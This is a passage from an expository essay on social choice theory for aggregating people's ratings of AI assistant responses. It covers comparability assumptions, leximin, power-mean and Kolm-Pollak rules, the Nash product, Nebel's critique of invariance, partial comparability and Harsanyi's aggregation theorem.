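The proof also shows why the utilitarian rule ignores inequality. The worse-off person has 2 in (6, 2) and 3 in (3, 5), and the subtraction removes that difference. John Rawls and Sen criticised the rule for ignoring how utility is distributed. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that this disregard for distribution is already built into the assumption that levels cannot be compared.

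If we drop anonymity, people may count for different amounts. Roberts's version of the welfarism theorem applies, so we need only unrestricted domain, independence, weak Pareto and unit comparability. Under these conditions, we can give each person a weight so that the option with the higher weighted sum of utilities always ranks higher. No weight is negative, and at least one is positive. Options with equal weighted sums may rank either way unless the rule is continuous, in which case they tie. Strong Pareto makes every weight positive.

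Separate shifts let us subtract y's vector from both x's and y's, so comparing x with y is the same as comparing the change from y to x with no change. Adding two improvements gives another improvement, as does scaling one up or down. For any change, either it or its reverse is at least as good as no change. The improvements therefore lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the tilt of that boundary gives the weights.

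None of these conditions determines the weights. Giving Ann half the weight of the others has the same effect as halving her ratings, which changed the utilitarian choice from direct to decline in the original example. Whoever sets the weights can therefore cancel the effect of putting everyone's ratings in a common unit.

Weighted sums also give a short proof of the Arrow and Sen result for any number of people. Under non-comparability, shifting each person's numbers separately must not change the ranking, so the rule must follow a weighted sum. Suppose Ann and Cat both have positive weights, and Ann's weighted gain exceeds Cat's weighted loss. Multiplying Cat's numbers by a large enough constant makes her loss larger than Ann's gain, which reverses the ranking. Non-comparability requires the ranking to stay the same when one person's numbers are multiplied in this way, so only one person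 can have a positive weight.

### Comparing levels gives one position priority

Suppose we can compare only levels, and Cat is worse off than Ann whichever of two options we choose. One option gives Cat 2 and Ann 9, and the other gives Cat 1 and Ann 10. A single increasing function can turn 1, 2, 9 and 10 into 1, 2, 3 and 1,000 without changing any comparison of levels. Choosing Cat's preferred option still gains Cat 1 point, but Ann's loss rises from 1 point to 997. A rule that takes 1 point from Ann to give Cat 1 point must therefore also take 997. With only these two people, the rule must either always favor the worse-off person in such conflicts or always favor the better-off person.

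With more people, the rule can give priority to any position from the worst off to the best off. Blackorby and Bossert report that, once the welfarism theorem applies, anonymity, weak Pareto, continuity and level comparability leave only rules by rank, which pick a position, counting from the bottom, and rank options by the utility of whoever occupies it. Maximin picks the lowest position. In the running example, the sorted vectors are (1, 3, 12) for direct, (4, 4, 4) for balanced and (2, 5, 6) for decline. Balanced ranks first if the rule uses the lowest position, decline if it uses the middle one and direct if it uses the highest.

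Every rule by rank violates strong Pareto. Maximin, for instance, sees no improvement if Ann's number for direct rises from 12 to 1,000 while the others' numbers stay the same. Leximin does, because it moves to the next position whenever the lowest one ties. To single out leximin for three or more people, we replace continuity with strong Pareto and add two conditions:

- Separability: people who are indifferent among all the options have no effect on the ranking, however well or badly off they are.
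- Minimal equity: the rule does not side with the better-off person in every conflict between two people when nobody else is affected.

Without separability, a person who is unaffected by a choice can still influence it. Suppose a rule follows the preference of the person with the middle level of welfare. Ann and Cat disagree about two options, Cat is worse off than Ann under both, and Ben is indifferent. If Ben's welfare is 0, Cat is in the middle and the rule picks her preferred option. If it is 20, Ann is in the middle and the rule picks hers. Separability removes Ben's influence, so the rule must always side with the worse-off person (leximin) or always with the better-off person (leximax). Minimal equity excludes leximax, leaving leximin.

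Leximin is not continuous. It ranks (4, 4, 100) above (4, 4, 5), but lowering the first person's rating in (4, 4, 100) to 3.99 reverses the order. An error of 0.01 in the worst-off person's rating can therefore outweigh a difference of 95 for someone else. Maximin avoids this sudden reversal because it treats the two original vectors as equal. Human annotators' ratings are noisy, so the objection to leximin is practical as well as mathematical.

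D'Aspremont and Gevers compared leximin with the utilitarian rule. Both satisfy independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity, so in this comparison only the comparability assumption separates them. They warned that needing less information is a poor reason to choose leximin, since they doubted that an observer who can compare people at all would save much by comparing only levels. They ended by asking which rules satisfy the same conditions under full comparability.

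### Full comparability leaves a narrow choice

Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that, with three or more people, the welfarism theorem, anonymity, strong Pareto, separability, minimal equity and full comparability permit only leximin and the weakly utilitarian rules. A weakly utilitarian rule always prefers the higher sum but may break ties by other criteria. For example, it may prefer (3, 5) to (6, 2), which has the same sum but a lower minimum. If continuity replaces minimal equity, only the utilitarian rule remains, as Eric Maskin also showed in 1978.

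There is no compromise between the utilitarian rule and leximin. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty?*, calls this "a kind of impossibility theorem", because the utilitarian rule ignores distribution and leximin ignores the total once positions differ. He considers dropping separability the reasonable way to avoid it.

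Without full separability, we can weight people by their rank. One such rule, related to the Gini index of inequality, gives weights of 5, 3 and 1 to the lowest, middle and highest of three numbers. Balanced then scores 36, decline 31 and direct 26. Large gains for well-off people can still outweigh small losses for badly-off people, but how large the gains must be depends on how the people rank.

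An unaffected person can therefore change the result. Suppose one option gives Ann 8 and Cat 4, and another gives Ann 6 and Cat 5. If Ben has 0 either way, Cat's gain counts three times and Ann's loss once, so the second option wins by 21 to 20. If Ben has 10 either way, Cat's gain counts five times and Ann's loss three times, so the first option wins by 54 to 53.

D'Aspremont and Gevers derive these rank-weighted sums from anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity, full comparability and a weaker form of separability that applies only when we compare people in the same ranks. They add the Pigou-Dalton principle to ensure that lower positions never receive less weight than higher ones. Under this principle, a transfer of utility from a better-off to a worse-off person must not make things worse if it does not reverse their positions.

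A broader family of rules uses a set of weight lists, each with one weight per person, and scores each option by its lowest weighted average of people's utilities across the set. The rule is an ordinary weighted sum if the set contains a single list, and maximin if it contains every list. D'Aspremont and Gevers characterise this family using weak Pareto, continuity, full comparability and convexity, which requires that if x is at least as good as y, then so is any option whose utility vector lies between theirs.

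In 1980, Roberts found what all continuous rules of this kind have in common. As Sakamoto explains, full comparability and weak Pareto lead to a score that equals average utility plus a term that depends on how far people's utilities are from the average and doubles when those distances double. Full comparability thus leaves considerable room for rules to take inequality into account, and separability removes most of it.

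### More precise scales permit more rules

A more precise scale can also permit separable compromises. For three or more people, Blackorby and colleagues prove that continuity, anonymity, strong Pareto and separability require a rule to rank options by g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), where g is a continuous, increasing function. The proof uses no invariance condition. Adding one determines which functions g are allowed. Under full comparability, the graph of g must be a straight line, which gives the utilitarian rule.

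If the only change allowed is multiplying everyone's numbers by the same factor, g can be a power. For non-negative numbers, the score is then the sum of uʳ, with r above zero, which gives the power-mean family. Multiplying every number by 3 multiplies every score by 3ʳ, so the order stays the same. In the running example, r = 1 gives the sum, which ranks direct first. At r = 1/2, direct is first with 6.20, against 6.10 for decline and 6.00 for balanced. At r = 1/4, decline is first with 4.25, against 4.24 for balanced and 4.18 for direct. As r approaches zero, the order approaches that of the Nash product, which ranks balanced first.

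A negative number u contributes −β|u|ʳ, where the positive constant β sets how much losses below zero count. If r is under 1, the rule can rank an outcome higher because it concentrates harm on one person, which is unwelcome. With r = 1/2 and β = 1, for example, two people at −4 score −4 in total, while one person at 0 and another at −8 score about −2.83. Blackorby and colleagues note that the family is averse to inequality over the whole range only when r = 1 and β is at least 1. The rule then adds utilities, with extra weight on negative ones if β exceeds 1.

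The Kolm-Pollak family, named after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, applies when we may change utilities only by adding the same constant to everyone's. It includes the utilitarian rule and the rules that rank options by −(e^(−γu₁) + … + e^(−γuₙ)), with γ above zero. Adding a constant c to everyone's utility multiplies each of these exponential scores by e^(−γc), which leaves the order unchanged. As γ increases, the rule gives more priority to the worst off and approaches maximin. In the running example, it ranks "direct" first at γ = 0.1, "decline" at 0.2 and "balanced" at 1.

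The unit must stay fixed because doubling all the ratings has the same effect as doubling γ. At γ = 0.1, that would change the choice from direct to decline. The power means need a fixed zero instead. At r = 1/4, adding 10 to every rating changes the choice from decline to direct. A designer who uses either family must therefore justify the fixed unit or the fixed zero, then choose r and β or γ, which the theorems don't determine.

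### A shared zero allows a head count

When people share only a zero, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's head count, described earlier, satisfies weak Pareto. If everyone is better off under one option than another, that option cannot leave more people below zero, and if the counts are equal, the person who breaks ties prefers it. The same person always breaks ties, but they are not a dictator because their preference decides only ties.

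With the zero at 2.5, as before, direct and decline tie for second behind balanced, so their order depends on who breaks the tie. Ann would put direct second, while Ben or Cat would put decline second.

We can't make this rule anonymous without giving up something else. Among options that leave everybody above zero, we may still stretch each person's numbers separately, so the earlier two-person proof applies and one person must win every conflict. If we leave ties unbroken, the head count becomes anonymous but treats (1, 1, 1) and (9, 9, 9) as equally good, which violates weak Pareto. The conditions also allow a rule that gives more weight to keeping Ann above zero than to keeping Ben above zero and breaks ties the same way.

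### The Nash product and negative utilities

Separate ratio scales allow each person's utilities to be multiplied by a different positive number. This leaves the Nash product's order unchanged, just as halving Ann's ratings did. If utilities are positive and a rule must satisfy continuity, strong Pareto and the conditions of the welfarism theorem, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that this assumption permits only weighted products, which raise each person's utility to a fixed positive power before multiplying. Anonymity makes the powers equal and gives the ordinary Nash product.

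The proof takes logarithms. Multiplying a utility by a constant shifts its logarithm, so separate ratio scales for the utilities become separate shifts of their logarithms. The result about weighted sums then applies to the logarithms, and a weighted sum of logarithms ranks options the same way as a weighted product of the original utilities. We can also sort and divide, as we sorted and subtracted before. For example, the vectors (6, 2) and (3, 4) both have a product of 12. Sorting gives (2, 6) and (3, 4), and dividing each position by its smaller number gives (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 1), which tie by anonymity.

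The product needs a baseline because the theorem requires each person's utility to have a fixed zero. John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining uses a status quo option as the baseline, which violates independence, as noted earlier. Nash's formula also does not rank options that would put anyone at or below the baseline. If a developer used an assistant's current behaviour as the baseline, the formula could not rank any change that made even one person worse off.

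*Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Weymark and Tsui, 1997) characterises all the continuous rankings of utility vectors that satisfy a Pareto condition when each person has a separate ratio scale. With weak Pareto, the ranking must follow a weighted product if utilities are positive or non-negative, and must be a dictatorship if utilities may also be negative. With strong Pareto, the ranking must still follow a weighted product if utilities are positive, but no continuous ranking meets the conditions if utilities can be zero or negative.

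Allowing zeros is enough to make a continuous product rule violate strong Pareto. For any positive ε, the vectors (ε, 2) and (2ε, 1) have the same product, so the rule ranks them equally. As ε approaches zero, they approach (0, 2) and (0, 1), so the rule must rank those equally too, even though one person is better off under (0, 2) and nobody is worse off. The same problem arises if the components are raised to unequal powers before being multiplied.

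If utilities can be negative, a short argument for two people, Ann and Ben, leads back to the impossibility without comparisons. Multiplying their utilities by separate positive numbers never changes (0, 0), but it can turn (−1, 1) into (−0.001, 1,000) or (−1,000, 0.001). The rule must therefore rank every vector with Ann below zero and Ben above it on the same side of (0, 0), or treat them all as equal to it. They can't all be equal, because both people prefer (−0.5, 2) to (−1, 1). If they all rank below (0, 0), letting Ann's loss shrink to zero shows that (0, 1) is no better than (0, 0), which violates strong Pareto because Ben has gained and nobody has lost. If they all rank above it, letting Ben's gain shrink to zero shows that (−1, 0) is no worse than (0, 0), which also violates strong Pareto because Ann has lost and nobody has gained.

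### Assumptions and surviving rules

Every result in the table also assumes that the rule follows one fixed ranking of utility vectors, as in the welfarism theorem. Utilities may have any sign unless a row restricts them to positive values. An asterisk marks results that need at least three people.

| Assumption | Surviving rules | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No comparisons, ordinal or cardinal | Dictatorship | Weak Pareto, continuity |
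| No comparisons, ordinal or cardinal | None | Weak Pareto, anonymity |
| Unit comparability | Weighted sums | Weak Pareto, continuity |
| Unit comparability | Utilitarian rule | Strong Pareto, anonymity |
| Level comparability | Rules by rank, including maximin | Weak Pareto, anonymity, continuity |
| Level comparability | Leximin* | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, minimal equity |
| Full comparability | Leximin and weakly utilitarian rules* | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, minimal equity |
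| Full comparability | Utilitarian rule* | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity |
| Full comparability | Rank-weighted sums | Strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity, separability within ranks |
| Common ratio scale | Power means* | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity |
| Common shift only | Kolm-Pollak rules, including the utilitarian rule* | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity |
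| Shared zero only | Head count with a fixed tie-breaker, among others | Weak Pareto, non-dictatorship |
| Separate ratio scales, positive utilities | Nash product | Strong Pareto, anonymity, continuity |
| Separate ratio scales, utilities of any sign | Dictatorship | Weak Pareto, continuity |
| Separate ratio scales, utilities of any sign | None | Strong Pareto, continuity |

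## Whether invariance conditions ask too much

The theorems in the previous section rely on the idea that a rule should treat two profiles alike if they describe the same facts in different numbers. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, argues forcefully for this idea before rejecting part of the argument. Suppose we can measure welfare in utils or shmutils, and one util equals a fixed number of shmutils. If a rule ranked direct first when we used utils but decline first when we used shmutils, we would have to discover the correct unit of welfare before we could choose. Nebel compares this to being willing to run a distance in miles but not the same distance in kilometres.

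Few people dispute that much. Critics of the standard conditions argue that they require a good deal more.

### A new unit or a real change

If every rating in the example doubles, we may have switched to a unit half the size, or Ann, Ben and Cat may all have become twice as well off. A utility profile contains only numbers, so both cases give the same profile, and a rule defined on profiles has to treat them alike. Sen noticed this in 1977. He thought invariance was reasonable for a change of unit but quite restrictive for a real change, since people might reasonably judge inequality differently when everyone is better off.

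Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, illustrate the problem with two people. Option x gives them 40 and 70, and option y gives them 50 each. We can read the numbers as life expectancies in years. Suppose a policy compares sums if everyone reaches at least 25 under both options, and otherwise compares only the worst-off person. It ranks x higher, by 110 to 100. If these life expectancies are all halved, the options give (20, 35) and (25, 25). One person now falls below 25 under x, so the policy compares the worst-off and ranks y higher, by 25 to 20.

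Now we record the shorter lives in half-years, which returns the numbers to (40, 70) and (50, 50). Invariance to a change of unit requires y to stay ahead, but independence requires x to be ahead because the numbers are the same as at the start. The standard framework therefore excludes the policy, although the policy's rankings never depended on whether we count in years or half-years.

Full comparability similarly restricts attitudes to inequality. In an example from Roberts, if (10, 10) is exactly as good as (8, 14), it must also be exactly as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18), because halving or doubling everyone's distance from 10 can't change the ranking. A designer who would accept a small gap between people for a higher average can't refuse a large gap when the ratio of gains to losses is the same.

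Nebel shows that even a common ratio scale conflicts with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Prioritarians in this sense accept strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, continuity and a strict Pigou-Dalton principle, under which a transfer that narrows the gap between two people always makes things better. By continuity, some loss w exactly cancels a gain of 1, so (1, −w, 0, 0) ties with four zeros. On a common ratio scale, doubling everyone's welfare must preserve the tie, so (2, −2w, 0, 0) also ties with the zeros. Transferring 1 from the first person to the third, and w from the fourth to the second, gives (1, −w, 1, −w), which must be better than the zeros by the Pigou-Dalton principle. But this vector repeats the original exchange for a second pair of people, so by separability and anonymity it ties with the zeros. No prioritarian rule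 can therefore satisfy this invariance condition if welfare can be negative as well as positive.

### Recording the scale with the numbers

To remedy this, Morreau and Weymark give the rule two inputs, the utility profile and the scale for each person's numbers. A scale consists of the possible values and an interpretation of each one, much as a marking rubric defines what earns an A. Pareto indifference and independence then apply only when the scales are the same. Invariance applies only when the numbers and the scales change together, for example when all the numbers double and a 2 comes to mean what a 1 meant before. The policy on life expectancy satisfies all these conditions, with a threshold of 25 on the scale of years and 50 on the scale of half-years.

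This makes the standard theorems much weaker. Each combination of scales still has one ranking of utility vectors, but the rankings can differ between combinations. We may choose any ranking that meets the other conditions on one set of scales, and invariance only determines how it translates to the others. Anonymity, strong Pareto and unit comparability no longer single out the utilitarian rule. If everyone uses the same scale, they require only that the ranking treat people symmetrically and favor any change that benefits someone and harms nobody. Even under ordinal non-comparability, rules that respond to two or more people are possible. Morreau and Weymark explain that Arrow's theorem still holds, but that the interpretations contain information that people's preferences lack.

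A designer can use this freedom only if the interpretations are known. An annotation form can define a 4 as "accurate, with minor omissions", which might support comparisons between annotators. But if a harsh grader and a lenient one understand that definition differently, they are using different scales, and nobody has recorded which scale each grader uses.

Nebel's more basic objection is that adopting the remedy means we stop looking for a single function that gives the right ranking whichever equivalent scale we use.

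### Constants with units

Nebel (2021) proposes treating welfare as a quantity with a unit, like a mass of 5 kg, and giving the constants in a rule units too. Suppose a tree starts at one metre and doubles in height every year. After a time t, its height in metres is 2 to the power of t/(1 year). We can measure t in months if we also write the constant as 12 months, so the formula doesn't imply that the year is the one correct unit of time.

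The Kolm-Pollak rules from the previous section work the same way. If we rewrite the ratings in half-points, they all double, but a γ of 0.1 per point becomes 0.05 per half-point, so direct stays first. If the three people really become twice as well off under every option, γ remains 0.1 per point and decline comes first. The same reasoning applies to a threshold below which people get priority. A designer must still choose the constant. Nebel grants that needing one may count against a rule, but thinks this is a poor reason to reject a rule that is otherwise ethically attractive.

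Constants with units would also let a designer reward something other than welfare, for example by adding 5 points to the sum for any accurate answer. Roberts shows that unit comparability rules out such trade-offs even without the Pareto condition, because changing the unit changes how much welfare the 5 points can outweigh. Under full comparability, accuracy could affect how much weight each person's welfare gets, but the designer still could not add a separate bonus for it. If the bonus has a unit, we can convert it along with the ratings, and the ranking stays the same.

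### Welfare without numbers

*Ethics without numbers* (Nebel 2023) replaces the numbers that represent welfare with the welfare levels themselves. We then state directly which relations hold between these levels, such as whether we can only rank everyone's levels or can also compare the sizes of gains and losses. Moving everyone to different levels is then always a real change, so we can't defend invariance by saying that only the notation has changed.

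This allows rules that single out a particular level. One such rule counts the people above the level and breaks ties by leximin. It needs only comparisons of levels, and it satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and separability. In the standard framework, only leximin and leximax meet all of these requirements. With the level at 2.5, the rule ranks balanced first, decline second and direct third in the example. Nebel compares this to a collector who keeps only stones above a certain point on the Mohs scale of hardness, which is possible even though the scale only orders minerals.

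Another rule uses no comparisons between people's welfare. For each person we fix a step size, divide that person's gain or loss by it, and add the results. Nebel regards the steps as part of the rule, not as facts about welfare, but they still determine how much Ann must gain to make up for Cat's loss. Doubling Ann's step has the same effect as halving her ratings. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) similarly concludes that social choice can do without comparisons of welfare on a narrow reading of that claim, but not on a broader one.

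Nebel's framework also reveals an assumption in the theorem that derives the utilitarian rule from unit comparability. If people's levels can't be compared, it makes no sense to give Ann's level to Cat, so ordinary anonymity places no constraint on the rule. The theorem needs the stronger condition that exchanging people's gains and losses makes no difference, which Nebel calls interval anonymity. Interval anonymity and strong Pareto together imply the utilitarian rule, without any invariance condition.

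In the example, moving from "decline" to "direct" changes the three people's welfare by 10, −2 and −5. If "direct" were 1 point worse for everyone, the changes would be 9, −3 and −6, which add up to zero. Making a change of (9, −3, −6), then (−6, 9, −3), then (−3, −6, 9) returns everyone to where they started. By interval anonymity, the three steps are all improvements, all deteriorations or all neutral, and only neutral steps can lead back to the start. The reduced version of "direct" therefore ties with "decline". The actual version is 1 point better for everyone than the reduced one, so by strong Pareto it is better than "decline".

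Nebel finds the argument for utilitarianism less compelling in this form, because interval anonymity nearly assumes the conclusion.

The invariance conditions can still be defended in Nebel's framework by arguing that no rule should treat a level or a step as special unless the structure of welfare makes it so. One reason is that we may be unable to tell whether everyone is a little better off under every option than we think. If the ranking depended on that, we could never be sure the ranking was right. Nebel replies that the correct ranking need not be knowable, and that we may have direct evidence about which outcomes are better. This reply helps developers less, because they need a rule they can apply. Nebel does accept that a rule without special levels is preferable, other things being equal.

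Some of the old results can also be derived without an invariance assumption. In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel assumes that options can be combined so that their values to each person add up, as lengths do when we lay rods end to end. If the overall ranking must have the same additive structure, and values can't be compared between people, then a suitable form of independence and a Pareto condition imply dictatorship. With full comparability and anonymity, they imply that options are ranked by the sum of their values to each person.

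### Meaningless or unknown

We may be unable to compare Ann's gain with Cat's loss because the comparison is meaningless, so that nothing could make it true that Ann gains more than Cat loses, or because we don't know the answer. Roberts argues that the distinction matters because missing information can be estimated. We can also withhold a ranking until we know enough to tell which option has the higher sum.

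Under non-comparability, the ranking must stay the same whether we multiply Ann's numbers by 0.01 or by 100. But if there is a correct factor for putting her numbers on the same scale as other people's, a utilitarian would want different rankings in those two cases. When we don't know the factor, we could estimate it or wait until we learn it, but strict invariance instead requires the same ranking for every factor. A doctor who doesn't know a patient's weight may similarly estimate it or wait for a measurement, but wouldn't conclude that the right dose is the same at every weight.

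If the factors could take any value, withholding would leave only the rankings on which everyone agrees. This satisfies non-comparability without a dictator, and Arrow's theorem doesn't exclude it because it leaves many pairs unranked. In the example, it would rank none of the three pairs.

Roberts interprets the Borda rule as an estimate. If we know only each person's order, we have no reason to expect one step between neighbouring options to be larger than another, so we can count every step as 1. If we can also compare levels, we can number all the levels that occur, starting with 0 for the lowest. The seven different ratings in the example, 1 to 6 and 12, then become 0 to 6, and the sums are 8 for direct, 9 for balanced and 10 for decline. Both methods violate independence, because adding an option can change the estimates.

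Other options can also provide information without guesswork. Suppose we can tell only which of two gains or losses is larger. When we move from decline to direct, Ann's gain is larger than Cat's loss, and Cat's loss is larger than Ben's. We still can't tell whether the move raises the total, because Ann's gain might be larger or smaller than the two losses together. Now suppose a fourth option is worse for Cat than direct by exactly as much as Ben loses. Cat's loss from decline to the fourth option then equals the two losses together, and we can compare it with Ann's gain.

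Roberts proves that without such help, the only rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions gives equal weight to two people and none to anyone else. The utilitarian rule satisfies independence once we have the utility numbers, but we may need to consider other options to get those numbers.

### An unknown factor for Ann

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, noted that earlier work had considered only full comparability or no comparability, and proposed partial comparability. As before, we accept only the rankings that hold for every factor in a range. For example, we might know only that the factor k, which converts Ann's numbers to Ben and Cat's scale, lies between 0.5 and 1.

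| Comparison of sums | Difference | At k = 0.5 | At k = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct minus balanced | 8k − 4 | 0 | 4 | Direct ranks higher |
| Decline minus balanced | 3 − 2k | 2 | 1 | Decline ranks higher |
| Direct minus decline | 10k − 7 | −2 | 3 | Unranked |

Direct ties with balanced at k = 0.5 and has the higher sum at every other value in the range. Decline always has a higher sum than balanced. The order of direct and decline reverses at k = 0.7, so the ranking is incomplete, with both above balanced and neither above the other.

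If Ben's and Cat's factors could also lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1, independently of Ann's, only the ranking of direct above balanced would remain. For example, decline would rank below balanced if Ann's factor were 1 and the other two were 0.5.

Marcus Pivato's *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains* (2015) starts from incomplete comparisons of welfare itself instead of a range of factors. It supposes that we can sometimes, but not always, say that one change in a person's state brings a larger gain than another change, possibly for someone else. His earlier *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2009) suggests that even very weak comparisons can narrow down the Pareto-efficient options, those that we can't improve on for one person without harming another. All three options in the example are Pareto-efficient, and the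 range for k eliminates one.

Averaging over k gives a complete ranking. If k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, the expected sums are 13 for direct, 12.5 for decline and 11 for balanced. This calculation holds Ben and Cat's unit fixed. If we hold Ann's unit fixed instead, we multiply Ben's and Cat's numbers by 2 or 1 with equal probability. The expected sums become 18 for direct and 18.5 for decline, so decline now ranks first, although our beliefs about k haven't changed. Ranking the options this way therefore requires us to choose whose unit to hold fixed, as well as to assign probabilities to k.

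As a compromise, Roberts suggests ranking two options only if one of them very probably has the higher sum. If every value of k from 0.5 to 1 is equally likely, direct has a 60% probability of having a higher sum than decline, so a designer who required 90% would leave them unranked.

### Acting on an incomplete ranking

An assistant that receives the contested question has to choose a response. If the sum is the right standard, the incomplete ranking rules out the balanced answer but leaves the other two options unranked. Declining is one of those two, so it is not a neutral way out. More research on Ann's scale would help only if it showed whether k is above or below 0.7.

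Choosing arbitrarily each time can leave all three people worse off. Suppose the assistant's developers replace direct with decline, which is permissible because neither ranks above the other. They later replace decline with a version of direct that is half a point worse for everyone than the original. This is also permissible, because decline has the higher sum at k = 0.5 but the lower sum at k = 1. The developers could avoid this by picking one value of k in the range and using it for every decision. This would preserve both definite rankings, but the choice of k would still need a justification.

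A reward model that gives each response a single score can't leave direct and decline unranked, because any two scores are either equal or in a definite order. To keep them unranked, developers could score each response at both k = 0.5 and k = 1, and refer the choice to people whenever the two sets of scores rank the responses differently.

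## Rules that take each person's scale from their own preferences

The factor k that puts Ann's numbers on Ben and Cat's scale would be easier to justify if it followed from the three people's own preferences. Several rules derive it this way. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 helps explain them. It derives a weighted sum of utilities from assumptions about risk but does not determine the weights.

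### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about lotteries over options. A language model's policy is such a lottery, since it gives each possible response a probability.

Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility and that society does too. Expected utility requires an independence axiom, which is different from independence of irrelevant alternatives. If one lottery is better than another, it must stay better when we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportions. Harsanyi also assumed Pareto indifference, which means that society must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. He concluded that society's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant.

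In d'Aspremont and Gevers's proof, Pareto indifference makes society's utility a function of the vector of people's expected utilities. For example, a coin toss between direct and decline has the vector (7, 4, 3.5), which lies halfway between (12, 3, 1) and (2, 5, 6). Since society also ranks lotteries by expected utility, its utility for the coin toss lies halfway between its utilities for direct and decline. The same reasoning applies to any two lotteries and any probability, so society's utility must change at a constant rate along every straight line between vectors. Only a weighted sum plus a constant does this. Pareto indifference alone allows zero or negative weights, but strong Pareto lets us choose positive ones.

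In the example, no set of positive weights gives balanced the highest weighted sum. Suppose, as before, that Ann finds balanced exactly as good as a lottery with a 20% chance of direct and an 80% chance of decline. If Ben's and Cat's numbers also come from gambles, the lottery is worth 4.6 to Ben and 5 to Cat, while balanced is worth 4 to each. The lottery therefore has a higher weighted sum than balanced, so at least one of direct and decline must too. Maximin and the Nash product both chose balanced, so they conflict with Harsanyi's assumptions.

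The conflict can lead to choices that everyone opposes. Suppose a developer applies maximin to each possible outcome and averages the results. The coin toss between direct and decline then scores 1.5, the average of the two options' lowest numbers. An option that gives everyone 3 for certain scores 3, so it ranks above the coin toss even though all three people prefer the coin toss.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post, argues that an AI acting for humanity should add up people's utilities, because any other way of combining preferences risks a choice that is worse for everyone. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better.

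### The weights stay open

If we halve Ann's utilities and double her weight, every weighted sum stays the same. Her preferences between lotteries stay the same too, so Harsanyi's assumptions give us no reason to prefer either combination of scale and weight. They also allow any positive weight for Ann on her original scale, so they don't determine the choice between direct and decline.

The theorem doesn't settle which coefficient each person's utility gets, as the discussion under the LessWrong post shows. A reader raised the problem of the utility monster, an imaginary being that gets so much more utility from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would give it everything. The post's author replied that we can multiply the monster's utility by a small coefficient. The theorem permits that, but it would equally permit a small coefficient for Ann.

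Harsanyi considered only one utility profile, and Sen objected that the weights might change whenever people's preferences did. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, Mongin (1994) answered this by proving a version of the theorem for many profiles that also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives. The same weights then apply to every profile, and anonymity makes the weights equal.

This version also explains where the common unit comes from. Mongin shows that once the ranking depends only on utility vectors, the independence axiom for society's lotteries is equivalent to unit comparability. Suppose we mix each of two options with a third, giving the third a probability of one half. Each person's utilities for the two options are halved, and then half of that person's utility for the third is added. Unit comparability permits this change, and the independence axiom requires the ranking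 of the two options to stay the same.

The philosopher John Broome traces the comparison to the assumption that society can rank every pair of options. In some pairs, one option is better for Ann and the other is better for Cat, so anyone who can rank every pair must already be weighing Ann's gain against Cat's loss. Mongin agrees that the premises contain a comparison but doubts that it comes from any one of them.

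Even with equal weights, whoever records the utilities chooses each person's scale. D’Aspremont and Gevers point out that an observer could use different scales for two people with identical preferences over lotteries, which would give the person with the larger numbers more influence.

### What the sum adds up

Sen and the economist John Weymark questioned whether Harsanyi's sum is utilitarian. Utilitarians add up welfare, or the strength of people's preferences. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, and the expected-utility axioms don't imply that these utilities measure welfare or strength of preference.

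Suppose that Ann's utilities equal her welfare, but Ben and Cat are cautious about gambling with their welfare, so that for each of them welfare is the square of utility. Total welfare is then 22 for direct, 36 for balanced and 63 for decline. The unweighted sums of utilities are 16, 12 and 13, which puts direct first, because adding utilities this way treats Ben's and Cat's caution as if they had less at stake.

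Harsanyi replied that gambles are only a way to estimate how much each option matters to a person. Someone who risks a bad outcome for the chance of a direct answer presumably cares a lot about getting one. Most decision theorists disagree with this interpretation, and Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had already warned against it in 1957. Mongin gives a more limited defence. An observer who wants to account for people's attitudes to risk has a reason to use expected-utility functions, because other ways of numbering the same preferences lose that information. But Mongin accepts that logic doesn't connect these functions to strength of preference and that the evidence is mostly against a match, so only a moral claim could connect them.

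AI developers face a more practical difficulty because annotators rarely choose between gambles. They pick the better of two responses or rate them on a scale, so treating their ratings as utilities in Harsanyi's sense requires further argument.

Peter Diamond's 1967 objection concerns fairness. Suppose we can give one unit of utility to the first of two identical twins, or toss a coin to decide which twin gets it. Many people think the coin toss is better. We could also toss a coin to decide whether both twins get a unit or neither does. Some people like this option best because the twins always end up equal. All three options have an expected total of 1, so an unweighted sum treats them as equally good.

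Another reader of the LessWrong post argued that bargaining creates a similar problem. Suppose one agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips, another wants to turn it into staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. An AI that must leave neither agent worse off than fighting would have to prefer a coin toss between them to a certain victory for either. No weighted sum of their utilities can produce that preference, because the value of a lottery never exceeds the value of its best outcome.

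### Giving everyone the same range

Range normalisation sets each person's weight using their own best and worst options. It replaces uᵢ(x) with (uᵢ(x) − mᵢ) / (Mᵢ − mᵢ), where mᵢ and Mᵢ are person i's lowest and highest utilities. Each person's worst option then scores 0 and their best scores 1. Adding these scores gives the rule that *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions.

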